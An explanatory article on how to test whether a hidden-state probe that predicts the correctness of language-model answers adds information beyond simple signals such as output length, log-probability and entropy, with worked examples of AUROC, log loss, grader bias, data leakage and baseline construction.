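# Testing whether a probe adds information beyond output length and log-probability

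## What the test asks and how it is scored

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and predicts something about the model's output, most often whether an answer is correct. Researchers use probes to flag wrong answers, to decide when a system should abstain, and to study what the activations encode. However, simpler signals often predict the same outcome. Long solutions are wrong more often than short ones, as Kirin (2026) notes in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, and so are solutions that the model writes with low confidence. A probe that predicts errors well may therefore be measuring little besides length and confidence. To test this, researchers fit the best prediction they can from the simpler signals, add the probe, and check whether the prediction improves on held-out answers.

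### From hidden states to a probe score

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before writing each token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token position. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, each hidden state has 2,048 numbers. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, recorded this model's hidden states at every layer for the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer.

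The choice of which tokens to take the hidden state from can affect how well the probe predicts. Kirin averaged over many tokens. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared six ways of combining tokens, and using only the last token consistently gave poor results. The label, meaning the outcome to predict, can be any yes-or-no property. Theirs was whether a conversation could have serious real-world consequences, not whether an answer was correct.

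Training needs a collection of answers, each with its hidden state h and its label Y (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect). A linear probe multiplies every number in h by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

S = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The probe score S is an estimate of the probability that an answer is correct, with one number per answer. Logistic regression finds the weights w and the constant b that push S up on correct answers and down on incorrect ones, without changing the language model. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to study the layers of a neural network one at a time.

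A linear probe can detect only what a weighted sum can express, as *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift* (2026) acknowledges. The probe can still overfit, because it has 2,048 weights and only a few hundred answers to fit them to. Kazei therefore reduced each hidden state to 16 numbers before the regression, using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most.

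### Length, log-probability and entropy

A shortcut is an easy-to-compute signal that predicts the label without access to hidden states. The simplest is output length, the number of tokens in the answer. Most others come from the probabilities the model assigns to every token in its vocabulary at each step. A token's log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it when writing it. It is zero if the token was certain and more negative the less likely the token was.

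Suppose a model names the capital of Australia in four tokens:

| Token | It | is | Canberra | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Log-probability | −0.105 | −0.051 | −0.693 | −0.020 |

The log-probabilities sum to −0.87, the logarithm of the whole answer's probability, 0.42. Their mean is −0.22, and e^(−0.22) is about 0.80, a typical probability per token. The minimum, −0.693, is the log-probability of the one word on which the answer depends. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) lists more than a dozen such summaries.

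The summed log-probability depends on the answer's length. A 40-token answer with a mean log-probability of −0.05, or a probability of about 0.95 per token, has a sum of −2.0. This is lower than the short answer's −0.87, even though the model gave the longer answer's tokens a higher typical probability.

Entropy depends on the probabilities of all the tokens the model could write at a step, not just the one it wrote. It is H = −Σ p ln p, summed over the vocabulary. If "Canberra" has probability 0.5, "Sydney" 0.4 and "Melbourne" 0.1, the entropy is 0.94. If "Canberra" has probability 0.5 and fifty other tokens have 0.01 each, the entropy is 2.65. The log-probability of "Canberra" is the same in both cases, so the two measures are related but not interchangeable.

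### AUROC and log loss

Two measures of performance do most of the work. Take five answers with these probe scores:

| Answer | Label | Probe score | Loss on this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 0.9 | −ln 0.9 = 0.105 |
| B | incorrect | 0.7 | −ln 0.3 = 1.204 |
| C | correct | 0.6 | −ln 0.6 = 0.511 |
| D | correct | 0.4 | −ln 0.4 = 0.916 |
| E | incorrect | 0.2 | −ln 0.8 = 0.223 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. In the example, three correct answers (A, C and D) and two incorrect ones (B and E) make six pairs. A scores higher than both B and E, while C and D score higher than E but not B. The correct answer therefore scores higher in four of the six pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.67. Random scoring gives 0.5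 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened, and lower is better. Here it is 2.96 / 5 = 0.59. A predictor that gave every answer a 0.6 probability of being correct, matching the overall rate of correct answers, would have a log loss of 0.67.

The two measures can disagree. Halving all five scores keeps their ranking, so the AUROC stays at 0.67, but the log loss rises to 0.83, worse than the constant. AUROC depends only on order, whereas log loss also increases when probabilities are too high or too low. If answers of some kind are correct 70% of the time, the expected log loss is 0.61 for a prediction of 0.7 and 0.76 for a prediction of 0.9. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) gives the general proof that the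 true probability minimises expected log loss.

### Beating chance, beating the baseline, adding to the baseline

Papers about probes tend to run together three questions that can have different answers.

A probe beats chance if its AUROC is reliably above 0.5, which is a low bar. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for a linear probe that predicts whether a model's program will pass its tests. Prompt length in tokens also beat chance on its own, with an AUROC of 0.657.

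*Does the probe beat the composite baseline?* The composite baseline is one fitted predictor that uses all the chosen shortcuts together and no hidden states. The head-to-head difference is the AUROC of the probe alone minus that of the baseline. Subhnil and colleagues ran this comparison on mathematical reasoning in a 4-billion-parameter and an 8-billion-parameter model. Their probe (a small transformer, not a linear one) reached 0.81 on both, and a classifier using eleven features of the text reached 0.78 and 0.77. Before evaluating any probe, they had decided to credit it with using the hidden states only if it led by at least 0.05. The probe's lead fell short of that threshold, although its interval excluded zero.

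To test whether the probe adds to the composite baseline, one fits a combined model, which is the baseline with the probe as an additional input. The gain is the combined model's performance minus the baseline's. For log loss, the subtraction is reversed because lower is better. When Subhnil and colleagues added the probe score to their text features, AUROC rose by between 0.034 and 0.041.

Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011) draw the same distinction for new disease markers in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*. They insist on comparing the established predictors with the established predictors plus the new marker. Comparing the established predictors with the new marker alone shows which predicts better, not whether the marker adds information. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) apply the point to language models in *Conditional probing*, using a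 hypothetical representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word itself leaves it ambiguous. Such words are fairly rare, so the representation alone would predict part of speech much less accurately than a baseline that has only the word's identity, even though it would supply the information that baseline lacks.

A milder version of this appears in Kirin's data. The task was to predict, from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, whether a model would solve a logic puzzle. A baseline using token log-probabilities and facts about the question had an AUROC of 0.681. The hidden states alone had an AUROC of 0.683, and the two combined had 0.734. The hidden states alone therefore scored 0.002 higher than the baseline, and adding them to the baseline raised its AUROC by 0.053. However, the 95% interval for that gain runs from −0.006 to 0.109, so the data do not establish that the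 hidden states add anything.

The question about adding has an exact form. Write Z for the shortcuts. The probe has nothing to add if

P(Y | Z, S) = P(Y | Z)

The null hypothesis is that, among answers with the same length and log-probability, the probe score does not change the probability that an answer is correct. Suppose that 70% of the answers that are 100 tokens long with a mean log-probability of −0.1 are correct, and split these answers into a half with high probe scores and a half with low ones. If 70% are correct in both halves, and the same holds for every other combination of length and log-probability and every cutoff between high and low scores, the probe adds no information. It may still predict correctness much better than chance, because its score can rise and fall with length. If instead 85% are correct in one half and 55% in the other, the probe does add information.

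*Testing for improvement in prediction model performance* (Pepe, Kerr and colleagues, 2012) proves that the equation holds exactly when adding S leaves the AUROC unchanged. The theorem concerns the true probabilities, which fitted models only estimate. On a finite sample, the measured gain can be above zero by chance, or below zero because the extra input made the model overfit.

The equation concerns only one probe's score, so a better probe on the same hidden states might add information even if this one does not. The result also depends on which variables Z includes. With only log-probabilities in the baseline, the gain on Kirin's puzzles was 0.153. Adding facts about the question, such as the number of steps in its proof, reduced the gain to 0.053.

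### Training, validation and test data

These numbers mean little if the probe was trained on the answers it scores, so researchers usually split the data into three parts. They fit the probe's weights on the training data, use the validation data to make other choices, such as which layer to probe, and compute the reported result on test data that they leave untouched until the end.

Researchers often skip the validation step when they choose a layer. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) reports the best AUROC across layers and acknowledges that the layer was chosen using the same scores. Kazei compared the best of 29 probe layers with the best of four baselines, and warns that this gives the probe a slight advantage even when the hidden states hold no signal.

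A single test set wastes data when answers are few. Cross-validation avoids this by dividing the data into, say, five parts called folds. One trains the probe on four folds, scores the fifth, and repeats until every fold has been scored. Each answer then has an out-of-fold score, which comes from a probe trained without that answer's question. The compression and rescaling of hidden states must also be fitted on the training folds only.

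All the answers to one question belong in the same fold, so that the probe is never tested on a question it was trained on. Researchers usually sample several answers to each question, and those answers share a topic, a difficulty and often a label. If some of them are in the training data and others in the test data, the probe can score well by matching a test answer to training answers to the same question. Kirin traced inflated results in earlier work to this mistake.

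A leak can distort a result while barely changing the AUROC. Subhnil and colleagues split their data both ways, and under the split that ignored questions, 97.6% of validation answers shared a problem with a training answer. The AUROC differed by less than 0.01 between the splits. But the difference in how often the 4-billion-parameter model's probe missed two kinds of failure went from 0.037 to 0.085, past the 0.08 they had set as the smallest effect worth counting. The probe's gain over length and log-probability is also a small difference, so a leak could distort it even when the AUROC is steady.

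### The order of work

The first step is to choose the label and the point at which hidden states are read, because a mistake in either undermines the later results. Kirin's original test took hidden states from the text before the final-answer line. In one set of logic puzzles, 56% of the parseable answers had already stated the correct conclusion by that point, so the probe may have been detecting a correct answer already in the text rather than predicting one. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the label depended on the token limit and so partly measured length. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of all answers counted as correct, compared with 94.2% of the parseable answers at 448 tokens.

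Next, the researcher builds the composite baseline from signals available at the same moment as the hidden states, so the length of the finished answer is not a fair baseline for a probe that reads only the prompt. They then compare correct and incorrect answers of similar length and confidence to see whether the probe still separates them. After that, they add the probe to the baseline and calculate an interval for the gain that allows for several answers coming from one question. Finally, they compare the gain with a margin, the smallest gain that would matter, which they must set before seeing the results.

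## Why length and log-probability predict the same outcomes as a probe

Length and log-probability can match a probe's accuracy for several reasons. Wrong answers may really be longer and less confident than right ones. The grading procedure may mark long answers wrong even when they are right, so that length predicts the label without predicting correctness. The hidden states also carry the log-probability, and the way researchers choose and combine tokens can make the probe's input depend on the answer's length. The cause matters because a better grader removes bias from the labels but leaves any real link between length and error.

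### Length and confidence as signs of error

In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) measured how well length alone detects wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered questions from NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. The simplest detector used the length of one answer. Two others used the mean and the standard deviation of length over several sampled answers to the same question.

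The comparison included three established detectors. Perplexity is e raised to minus the mean log-probability, so it is high when confidence is low. Semantic entropy measures how much the sampled answers differ in meaning, and Eigenscore measures how much their hidden states differ. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the three collections:

| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
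| Mean length of sampled answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Standard deviation of length | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |

Perplexity scored 0.113 higher than the length of one answer on Llama but 0.058 lower on Mistral, so a baseline that uses only one of them could be weak on either model. On Mistral, Eigenscore had almost the same AUROC as the answer's length. Its scores also correlated with length, at 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral. Eigenscore is not a trained probe, and the correlation does not prove that its accuracy comes from length. But anyone who compared it only with chance would have attributed its result to the hidden states, without seeing that length gives nearly the same result on Mistral.

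The pattern also holds for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning, called a trace, before they answer. On all four benchmarks in *U-Space* (2026), the median incorrect trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one. The lengths of correct and incorrect traces overlapped substantially, so length was useful on average but could not reliably show whether a single answer was correct.

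Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, tested trace length on ten datasets. For OpenThinker2-32B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-32B, trace length had an average AUROC of 0.728, compared with 0.744 for the probability of the whole output. Length may predict errors because hard questions need longer traces and also produce more errors. To check this, the researchers sorted 10,000 mathematics problems into difficulty levels, and length still beat chance within each level. However, GPT-4o rated the difficulty, and its ratings may not match what is difficult for the model being tested.

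GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method for training reasoning models, divides each response's reward signal by the response's length. This softens the penalty on long wrong answers and might teach a model to make its wrong answers longer. Training a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO raised the average AUROC of length from 0.558 to 0.585. A variant without the division raised it to 0.591, so the division does not explain the increase.

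Devic and colleagues conclude that reasoning training makes length informative. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, disputes this. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, length had a mean AUROC of 0.872 in four reasoning models and 0.878 in four models without reasoning. Althoubi attributes the disagreement to answer format. The AUROC of length ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics but only from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions, and most of Devic and colleagues' datasets are closer to multiple choice. This explains why length predicted so little in their models without reasoning training, but not why it predicted more on the same datasets after training. Both results would fit if length is informative only when it can vary enough, which either a long problem or reasoning training can allow.

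The link between confidence and correctness also varies. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested 46 uncertainty measures on three small open models and found that their link with hallucination varied widely and was often weak. The direction can change too. Althoubi fitted a linear predictor to six signals from Qwen3-8B, and the weight on the answer's log-probability was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on, so with reasoning on, a more confident answer counted as more likely to be wrong. These weights depend on the other five signals, so they do not show that the effect of log-probability on its own reverses, but they are a reason to fit its direction from data.

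Length and confidence are also different signals. *Know What You Know* (2026) studied reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and found that the entropy of the final answer was not strongly related to its length. Incorrect answers tended to have higher entropy than correct ones of similar length.

A probe can predict a label less accurately than length does, even when the label seems to require detailed knowledge of the reasoning. Subhnil and colleagues tried to locate the step at which a trace goes wrong. No single probe they tested did this more accurately than a rule based only on trace length. With the 4-billion-parameter model, a probe trained specifically to find the failing step did not beat the rule in any of ten runs.

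### Labels that depend on length

The label usually comes from an automatic grader, and some graders are sensitive to length. A common one is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and a reference answer share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the number of words in the answer, recall is the same length divided by the number of words in the reference, and the F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

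Suppose the reference answer is "Canberra". The answer "It is Canberra" has a precision of 1/3, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.5. "The capital city of Australia is, of course, Canberra" has a precision of 1/9 and an F1 of 0.2. With a threshold of 0.3, which several studies use, the grader marks the first answer correct and the second incorrect. Janiak and colleagues found that Mistral's answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below this threshold, whether or not they were accurate.

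Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out what such mistakes do to AUROC. Let A be the AUROC that a score would have against the true labels. Let p be the share of answers graded correct that really are correct, and q the share of answers graded incorrect that really are incorrect. AUROC compares one answer from each graded group. Because the grader makes mistakes, the true labels of the pair can take four forms:

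| Truth about the answer graded correct | Truth about the answer graded incorrect | Probability | Chance that the first scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | incorrect | pq | A |
| correct | correct | p(1 − q) | 0.5 |
| incorrect | incorrect | (1 − p)q | 0.5 |
| incorrect | correct | (1 − p)(1 − q) | 1 − A |

The last column assumes that, among answers with the same true label, the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the score. Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

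measured AUROC = 0.5 + (p + q − 1)(A − 0.5)

If p and q are both 0.9, every AUROC moves a fifth of the way towards 0.5. A probe with a true AUROC of 0.80 has a measured AUROC of 0.74, and a baseline with a true AUROC of 0.70 has a measured AUROC of 0.66, so the probe's lead shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08. Random grading mistakes make differences look smaller, but on average they do not change which score has the higher AUROC.

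The formula fails when the grader's mistakes depend on something that also affects the score. The measured AUROC is too high if the grader wrongly favours the answers that a score ranks highly, and too low if it wrongly marks them down. For example, if 30 of 50 short answers and 30 of 50 long answers are correct, length is unrelated to correctness. If the grader then marks 10 of the correct long answers as incorrect, the answers graded correct are 30 short and 20 long, and those graded incorrect are 20 short and 30 long. A score that ranks short answers higher now has a measured AUROC of 0.60, although its true AUROC is 0.50. A probe that is unrelated to length and has a true AUROC of 0.80 has a measured AUROC of 0.74. Its lead over length shrinks from 0.30 to 0.14, and collecting more answers would not restore it.

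Training a probe on these labels makes the problem worse, because learning length helps the probe fit them. Including length in the composite baseline accounts for that part of the problem. But if the labels are also biased towards something the baseline omits, the probe could learn that bias and appear to improve on the baseline. Santilli and colleagues suggest rare words and writing style as possible examples but test neither.

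The experiments covered seven graders, eight uncertainty measures, four models and four question-answering datasets. Changing only the grader changed the ranking of the measures, and the probability of the whole answer, perplexity and trained probes changed rank the most. Length was competitive when the grader counted words shared by the answer and the reference answer or compared their numerical representations, but it ranked last when a language model did the grading.

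To check which graders were reliable, Santilli and colleagues had four people assess each of 450 answers. The language-model graders agreed best with the human assessments, followed by ROUGE-L recall. Recall is unaffected by answer length, but a response that lists several wrong answers alongside the right one still receives a full score. ROUGE-L F1 agreed less well and depended heavily on the threshold.

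Janiak and colleagues also found that the choice of grader had large effects. For Mistral on NQ-Open, replacing ROUGE labels with a language model's judgements lowered Eigenscore's AUROC from 0.873 to 0.669 and perplexity's from 0.852 to 0.584. However, their length results in the first table already use the language model's judgements, so grading bias like ROUGE's cannot explain all of length's accuracy. Santilli and colleagues told their models to answer in a single brief sentence, so the answers probably varied little in length, which may be why length was such a poor predictor in their results.

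Santilli and colleagues warn that a language-model grader's mistakes may correlate with an uncertainty measure that relies on the same model. The same worry applies to a probe on the grader's hidden states, which might predict the grader's mistakes as well as the model's. For mathematics and multiple-choice questions, exact matching of the final answer avoids judging the prose. Althoubi used it for this reason but found that it does not remove the problem completely. The exact-match grader marked a response wrong when it could not match it to one of the offered options, and such responses were systematically longer.

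### Log-probability inside the hidden states

A probe can also pick up log-probability directly. The model computes next-token probabilities from its last hidden state, so a probe on that state has access to the model's confidence at that step. The log-probabilities of the tokens already written come from earlier states, and a later state may not preserve them.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, tested whether it does. They used ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, to predict the mean log-probability of the text so far from a hidden state. They fitted it on ordinary sentences and tested it on three grammar benchmarks. The table gives R², the share of the variation in log-probability that the prediction accounts for:

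| Model | R² from the final token | R² across all positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.51 | 0.69 |

More than half of the variation is recoverable in every case. Wang and colleagues trained a linear probe for grammaticality on 50,000 sentences and on copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. Adding log-probability as an input did not consistently improve the probe's performance across models or benchmarks.

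A probe may not be using log-probability even if regression can recover log-probability from the hidden state and adding it as an input doesn't improve the probe. Suppose a hidden state contains only two numbers, the log-probability and a number unrelated to it. Regression recovers the log-probability perfectly, and adding it as an input doesn't help because the hidden state already contains it. Both results hold whichever number predicts the label. If only the log-probability does, the trained probe copies it and adds nothing to a log-probability baseline. If only the other number does, the probe ignores log-probability, and everything it predicts is new relative to that baseline.

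The experiment added log-probability to the hidden states, but testing the probe requires adding the probe to log-probability. Wang and colleagues have other evidence that the probe differs from log-probability. The correlation between the two scores was between 0.09 and 0.47. The probe was also better than log-probability at separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences and worse at separating plausible from implausible ones, which would be very unexpected if it only copied log-probability. Since the probe alone beat log-probability on grammar, a well-fitted combination of the two should also beat it, so the hidden states contain information about grammaticality that log-probability lacks. These results don't show whether the same is true of answer correctness, and a test of that would need length in the baseline too.

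### Pooling, token limits and cut points

The remaining shortcuts come from how researchers prepare the data. Averaging an answer's hidden states can preserve information about its length, even though it divides by the number of tokens. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 1 at the token that ends the answer and 0 everywhere else. Its average is 0.1 in a 10-token answer and 0.01 in a 100-token answer, which reveals the length exactly. The average of a number that drifts upwards with position in the text would also reveal length.

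Taking the maximum over tokens has a similar problem. If each token independently has a 1% chance of producing a high value, at least one does so in 9.6% of 10-token answers and 63.4% of 100-token answers. Length affects sums the most, including simple word counts. Althoubi counted hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait", and the count predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.815. Dividing the count by output length reduced the AUROC to 0.611, so much of its predictive power came from length.

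Token limits affect the label. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes how this happens with reasoning models. Someone copies a limit from a setup with short answers, the model reaches it in the middle of its reasoning, and the grader finds no final answer and gives a score of zero. Suppose 20 of 100 answers end this way, 60 of the 80 finished answers are correct, and length is unrelated to correctness among those 80. Every correct answer is shorter than the 20 unfinished ones, but length does no better than chance at separating correct answers from the 20 finished wrong ones, so its AUROC is 0.75. A probe that detects whether the model is still reasoning also does well, because every unfinished answer is marked wrong. Kirin's grade-school mathematics labels had this problem and changed with the token limit.

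The usual check is the truncation rate, the share of answers cut off by the limit. In an example from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), doubling the limit from 512 to 1,024 tokens cut this rate from 3.0% to 0.2% and raised accuracy by 1.14 percentage points, from 92.04% to 93.18%. If the other answers kept their labels, only about 41% of the newly finished ones were correct. The short limit had therefore mislabelled some answers, but the questions it affected were also much harder than average. Raising the limit is better than dropping unfinished answers, which would remove the false labels but also many of the hardest questions.

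Truncation can also distort comparisons between models. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), a small model trained with one method reached a 2,048-token limit in 25.7% of its reasoning traces on a mathematics task, compared with 12.5% for another method. The paper treats its comparison of the two methods as descriptive only, because the result reflects both the quality of the confidence score and the rate of truncation.

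To predict correctness before the model has given its answer, researchers take hidden states only from the text up to some cut point. If they cut just before the reference answer first appears, and keep the whole text when it never does, the cut point depends on the label. Correct answers would lose their endings and many incorrect ones would stay whole, so a probe could predict correctness from where the text stops.

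Without using labels, Kirin set the cutoff at 48 tokens, the longest opening in which at least 75% of the training responses had not yet stated an answer. In one test, an automatic detector found no answer in the first 48 tokens of 412 of 530 held-out responses, and a probe on the hidden states of those 412 had an AUROC of 0.758. But 15 of the 412 had already given an answer in a format that the detector missed.

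Cutting every answer at the same early point removes most of the information that length provides, but hidden states can still predict the outcome well. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), the best baseline of entropy and length reached an AUROC of 0.59 at a prefix of eight tokens, more than 0.21 below a linear probe. The paper removed obvious appearances of the answer but could not rule out subtler cues, such as part of a number. Its baseline also had no information about the question, whereas the model's hidden states may reflect the question's difficulty before any reasoning begins.

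## Building the composite baseline

If a baseline leaves out something that predicts the label, the probe gets credit for it. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) predicted Qwen2.5-7B's errors on 1,750 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Their baseline used the chosen letter, the wording of the options, the question, and confidence features such as the margins between the options and the agreement among repeated answers. Adding hidden states to this baseline raised the AUROC by 0.029, from 0.820 to 0.849. When they left out the confidence features, adding the same hidden states raised it by 0.257, from 0.568 to 0.825. The gain was larger because the baseline was much weaker, even though the combined model was slightly worse.

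### Choosing the features

A baseline for answer correctness can start from these features:

| Feature | What to record | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Output length | Number of tokens and its logarithm | With the logarithm, going from 100 to 200 tokens counts as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000 |
| Token limit | Whether the answer reached it | Graders usually mark unfinished answers wrong |
| Log-probability | Mean, minimum and sum | The minimum picks out one doubtful token that the mean can hide |
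| Entropy | Mean over the answer, and the value at the last token | It depends on the tokens the model did not write |
| Answer margin | Gap between the scores of the answer options | It measures confidence in the answer, without the surrounding words |
| Prompt length | Number of tokens | Longer questions are often harder |
| Known difficulty | Number of solution steps, or a human rating | Hard questions produce more errors |
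| Simple text features | Number of sentences, hedging words, position of the final answer | Wrong answers may be fragments or contain more backtracking |

The answer margin exists only when the model chooses among fixed options. A model gives every next token a raw score, called a logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. If it gives "YES" a probability of 0.6 and "NO" a probability of 0.3, the margin is ln(0.6 / 0.3) = 0.69, which is also the difference between the two logits. For predicting whether a statement is true, the margin keeps its sign, so a preference for "NO" makes it negative. For predicting whether the model's choice is correct, the margin is the gap between the chosen option and the runner-up.

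Difficulty is easy to leave out of the baseline because it is a property of the question, not the answer. Kazei compared a probe on the prompt's hidden states with four baselines, the most generous of which included the question's subject and an annotator's label of the question as well known, obscure, or too recent for the training data. On Qwen3-1.7B, the probe's accuracy at predicting correctness was only 2.4 percentage points higher than the strongest baseline's. Among the obscure questions alone, it was 2.5 points lower. Both differences were within the variation between folds.

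A difficulty feature can also leak the label. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) tested six vision-language models on 856 chest X-rays. They counted a response as a hallucination if it reported a finding absent from the X-ray's reference labels or missed one that was listed. One of their predictors was the X-ray's complexity, defined as the number of findings in those same labels. A model cannot miss a finding on an X-ray that has none, so this number partly determines the outcome. The number would also be unavailable for a new patient.

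### Giving the baseline the same information and training

The baseline should normally use only information available when the researcher takes the hidden states. For a probe on the prompt, this means features of the question; for a probe on the first 48 output tokens, it also includes the log-probabilities of those tokens.

Adding information that becomes available after the probe's score tests a different question, whether it would be better to wait. Kirin tested this by giving a baseline the length, log-probability and entropy of each finished answer, along with the number of other sampled answers that agreed with it. The early probe then made no measurable difference to which answers were accepted, so its remaining advantage was that its score came earlier.

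The baseline also needs the same training answers, folds and tuning as the probe. In Li and colleagues' procedure, this works as follows:

1. Divide the data into five folds, keeping all the answers to one question together.
2. On the training folds, fit a separate logistic regression to each group of features. Choose the penalty on large weights from four values, using cross-validation within those folds.
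3. Fit another logistic regression that takes the scores from the first ones as inputs and combines them.
4. Score the test fold, and repeat until every fold has been scored.

The hidden states go through the second step with the same four penalties. Combining predictors in this way is called stacking. The scores used to train the third step must be out-of-fold, or the combination would give the first predictors too much weight. Stacking is useful when the groups of features differ greatly in size. Li and colleagues had up to 100,000 word and character features for a piece of text and only six numerical confidence features, which might have had too little influence in a single model.

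They also chose the layer in advance, at 70% of the model's depth, which avoids the slight advantage that Kazei's search over 29 layers gave the probe. If the probe's layer is chosen by search, the baseline's feature set and model type should be too, and both searches should use only the training data.

### Fitting curves, interactions and combinations

A logistic regression on raw length assumes that the chance of an error always rises or always falls with length. Wang and Li sorted their 15,408 responses into five groups by length, and the hallucination rates, from shortest to longest, were 59.1%, 34.6%, 74.7%, 92.9% and 97.3%. A single weight on length cannot fit rates that fall and then rise. The shortest group included many responses from one model, BiomedCLIP, whose outputs were always short, so the effect of length also depended on the model. Within single models, length had an AUROC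 of up to 0.908, compared with 0.782 when Wang and Li pooled all six.

Gradient boosting can fit both patterns. It adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Subhnil and colleagues used it for their text baseline and found that a logistic regression on the same eleven features had a lower AUROC. A logistic regression can come closer with squared terms, length bands or products of features. The summed log-probability is already such a product, since it equals the mean log-probability multiplied by the length.

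However, a more flexible model can perform worse. When Li and colleagues replaced their logistic regression on Qwen's hidden states with a small neural network, AUROC on the multiple-choice questions fell from 0.829 to 0.783. The same could happen to a baseline trained on a few dozen errors, and an overfit baseline makes the probe look better. It is safest to try both a simple and a flexible version and choose between them by cross-validation on the training data.

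The baseline should also combine its features, because comparing the probe with only the best single feature overstates the gain. On GSM8K, Kirin's length features had an AUROC of 0.687 and the confidence features had 0.569, but together they reached 0.731. Adding hidden states raised the AUROC to 0.797, a gain of 0.066 over the combined features, compared with 0.110 over length alone.

Combining features does not always help this much. Wang and Li's logistic regression on length, the model's stated confidence, query type and X-ray complexity reached an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for one on length alone. One reason is that length already carried much of the information about query type. Requests for a diagnosis produced long responses and hallucination rates above 96% in the five models that generate text, while yes-or-no questions produced short responses and much lower rates. Among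 the yes-or-no questions, length had an AUROC of only 0.449.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Ranking the responses by raw length gave an AUROC of 0.782, and a logistic regression with length as its only input should produce almost the same ranking, but Wang and Li do not explain why their regression reached 0.843. Their baseline also used stated confidence instead of token log-probabilities, and this was unreliable because Qwen2-VL gave its confidence as 100% in 89% of its responses. The small improvement is therefore weak evidence of how much log-probability would add to length.

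A composite baseline can even do worse than one of its feature groups alone. Li and colleagues' baseline for Qwen on multiple-choice questions scored 0.006 below the confidence features alone, so about a fifth of the 0.029 gain only made up for that loss. They had decided before seeing the labels to accept a loss of up to 0.02 against any single group. Comparing the baseline with each group takes little extra work because the scores for each group already exist.

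### How the baseline changed Kirin's results

Kirin's study is a single-author preprint about one small model, but its November 2026 version is unusually informative because it reports the faults in earlier versions and repeats the tests without those faults. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and is "looped", meaning that it passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. For each answer, the probe used 24,576 numbers, which were the hidden states from three layers on every pass.

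| Test | Baseline features | Baseline | Hidden states | Both | Increase [95% interval] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, text before the answer | Length and confidence | 0.731 | 0.745 | 0.797 | 0.066 [0.021, 0.112] |
| Logic, first set, 48 tokens | Log-probability | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.758 | 0.243 [0.129, 0.365] |
| Logic, second set, 48 tokens | Log-probability | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0.153 [0.047, 0.259] |
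| Logic, second set, 48 tokens | Log-probability and question features | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.734 | 0.053 [−0.006, 0.109] |
| GSM8K, new problems, 96 tokens | Log-probability and question features | 0.620 | 0.632 | 0.678 | 0.059 [−0.039, 0.156] |

The probe's apparent success on GSM8K in the top row rests on two faults. Kirin ended the text at the final-answer line or just before the reference number first appeared, whichever came first, so the cut depended on the label. The 224-token limit also produced false labels. When Kirin repeated the procedure on 600 other problems, 747 of the 2,400 answers were correct but labeled incorrect.

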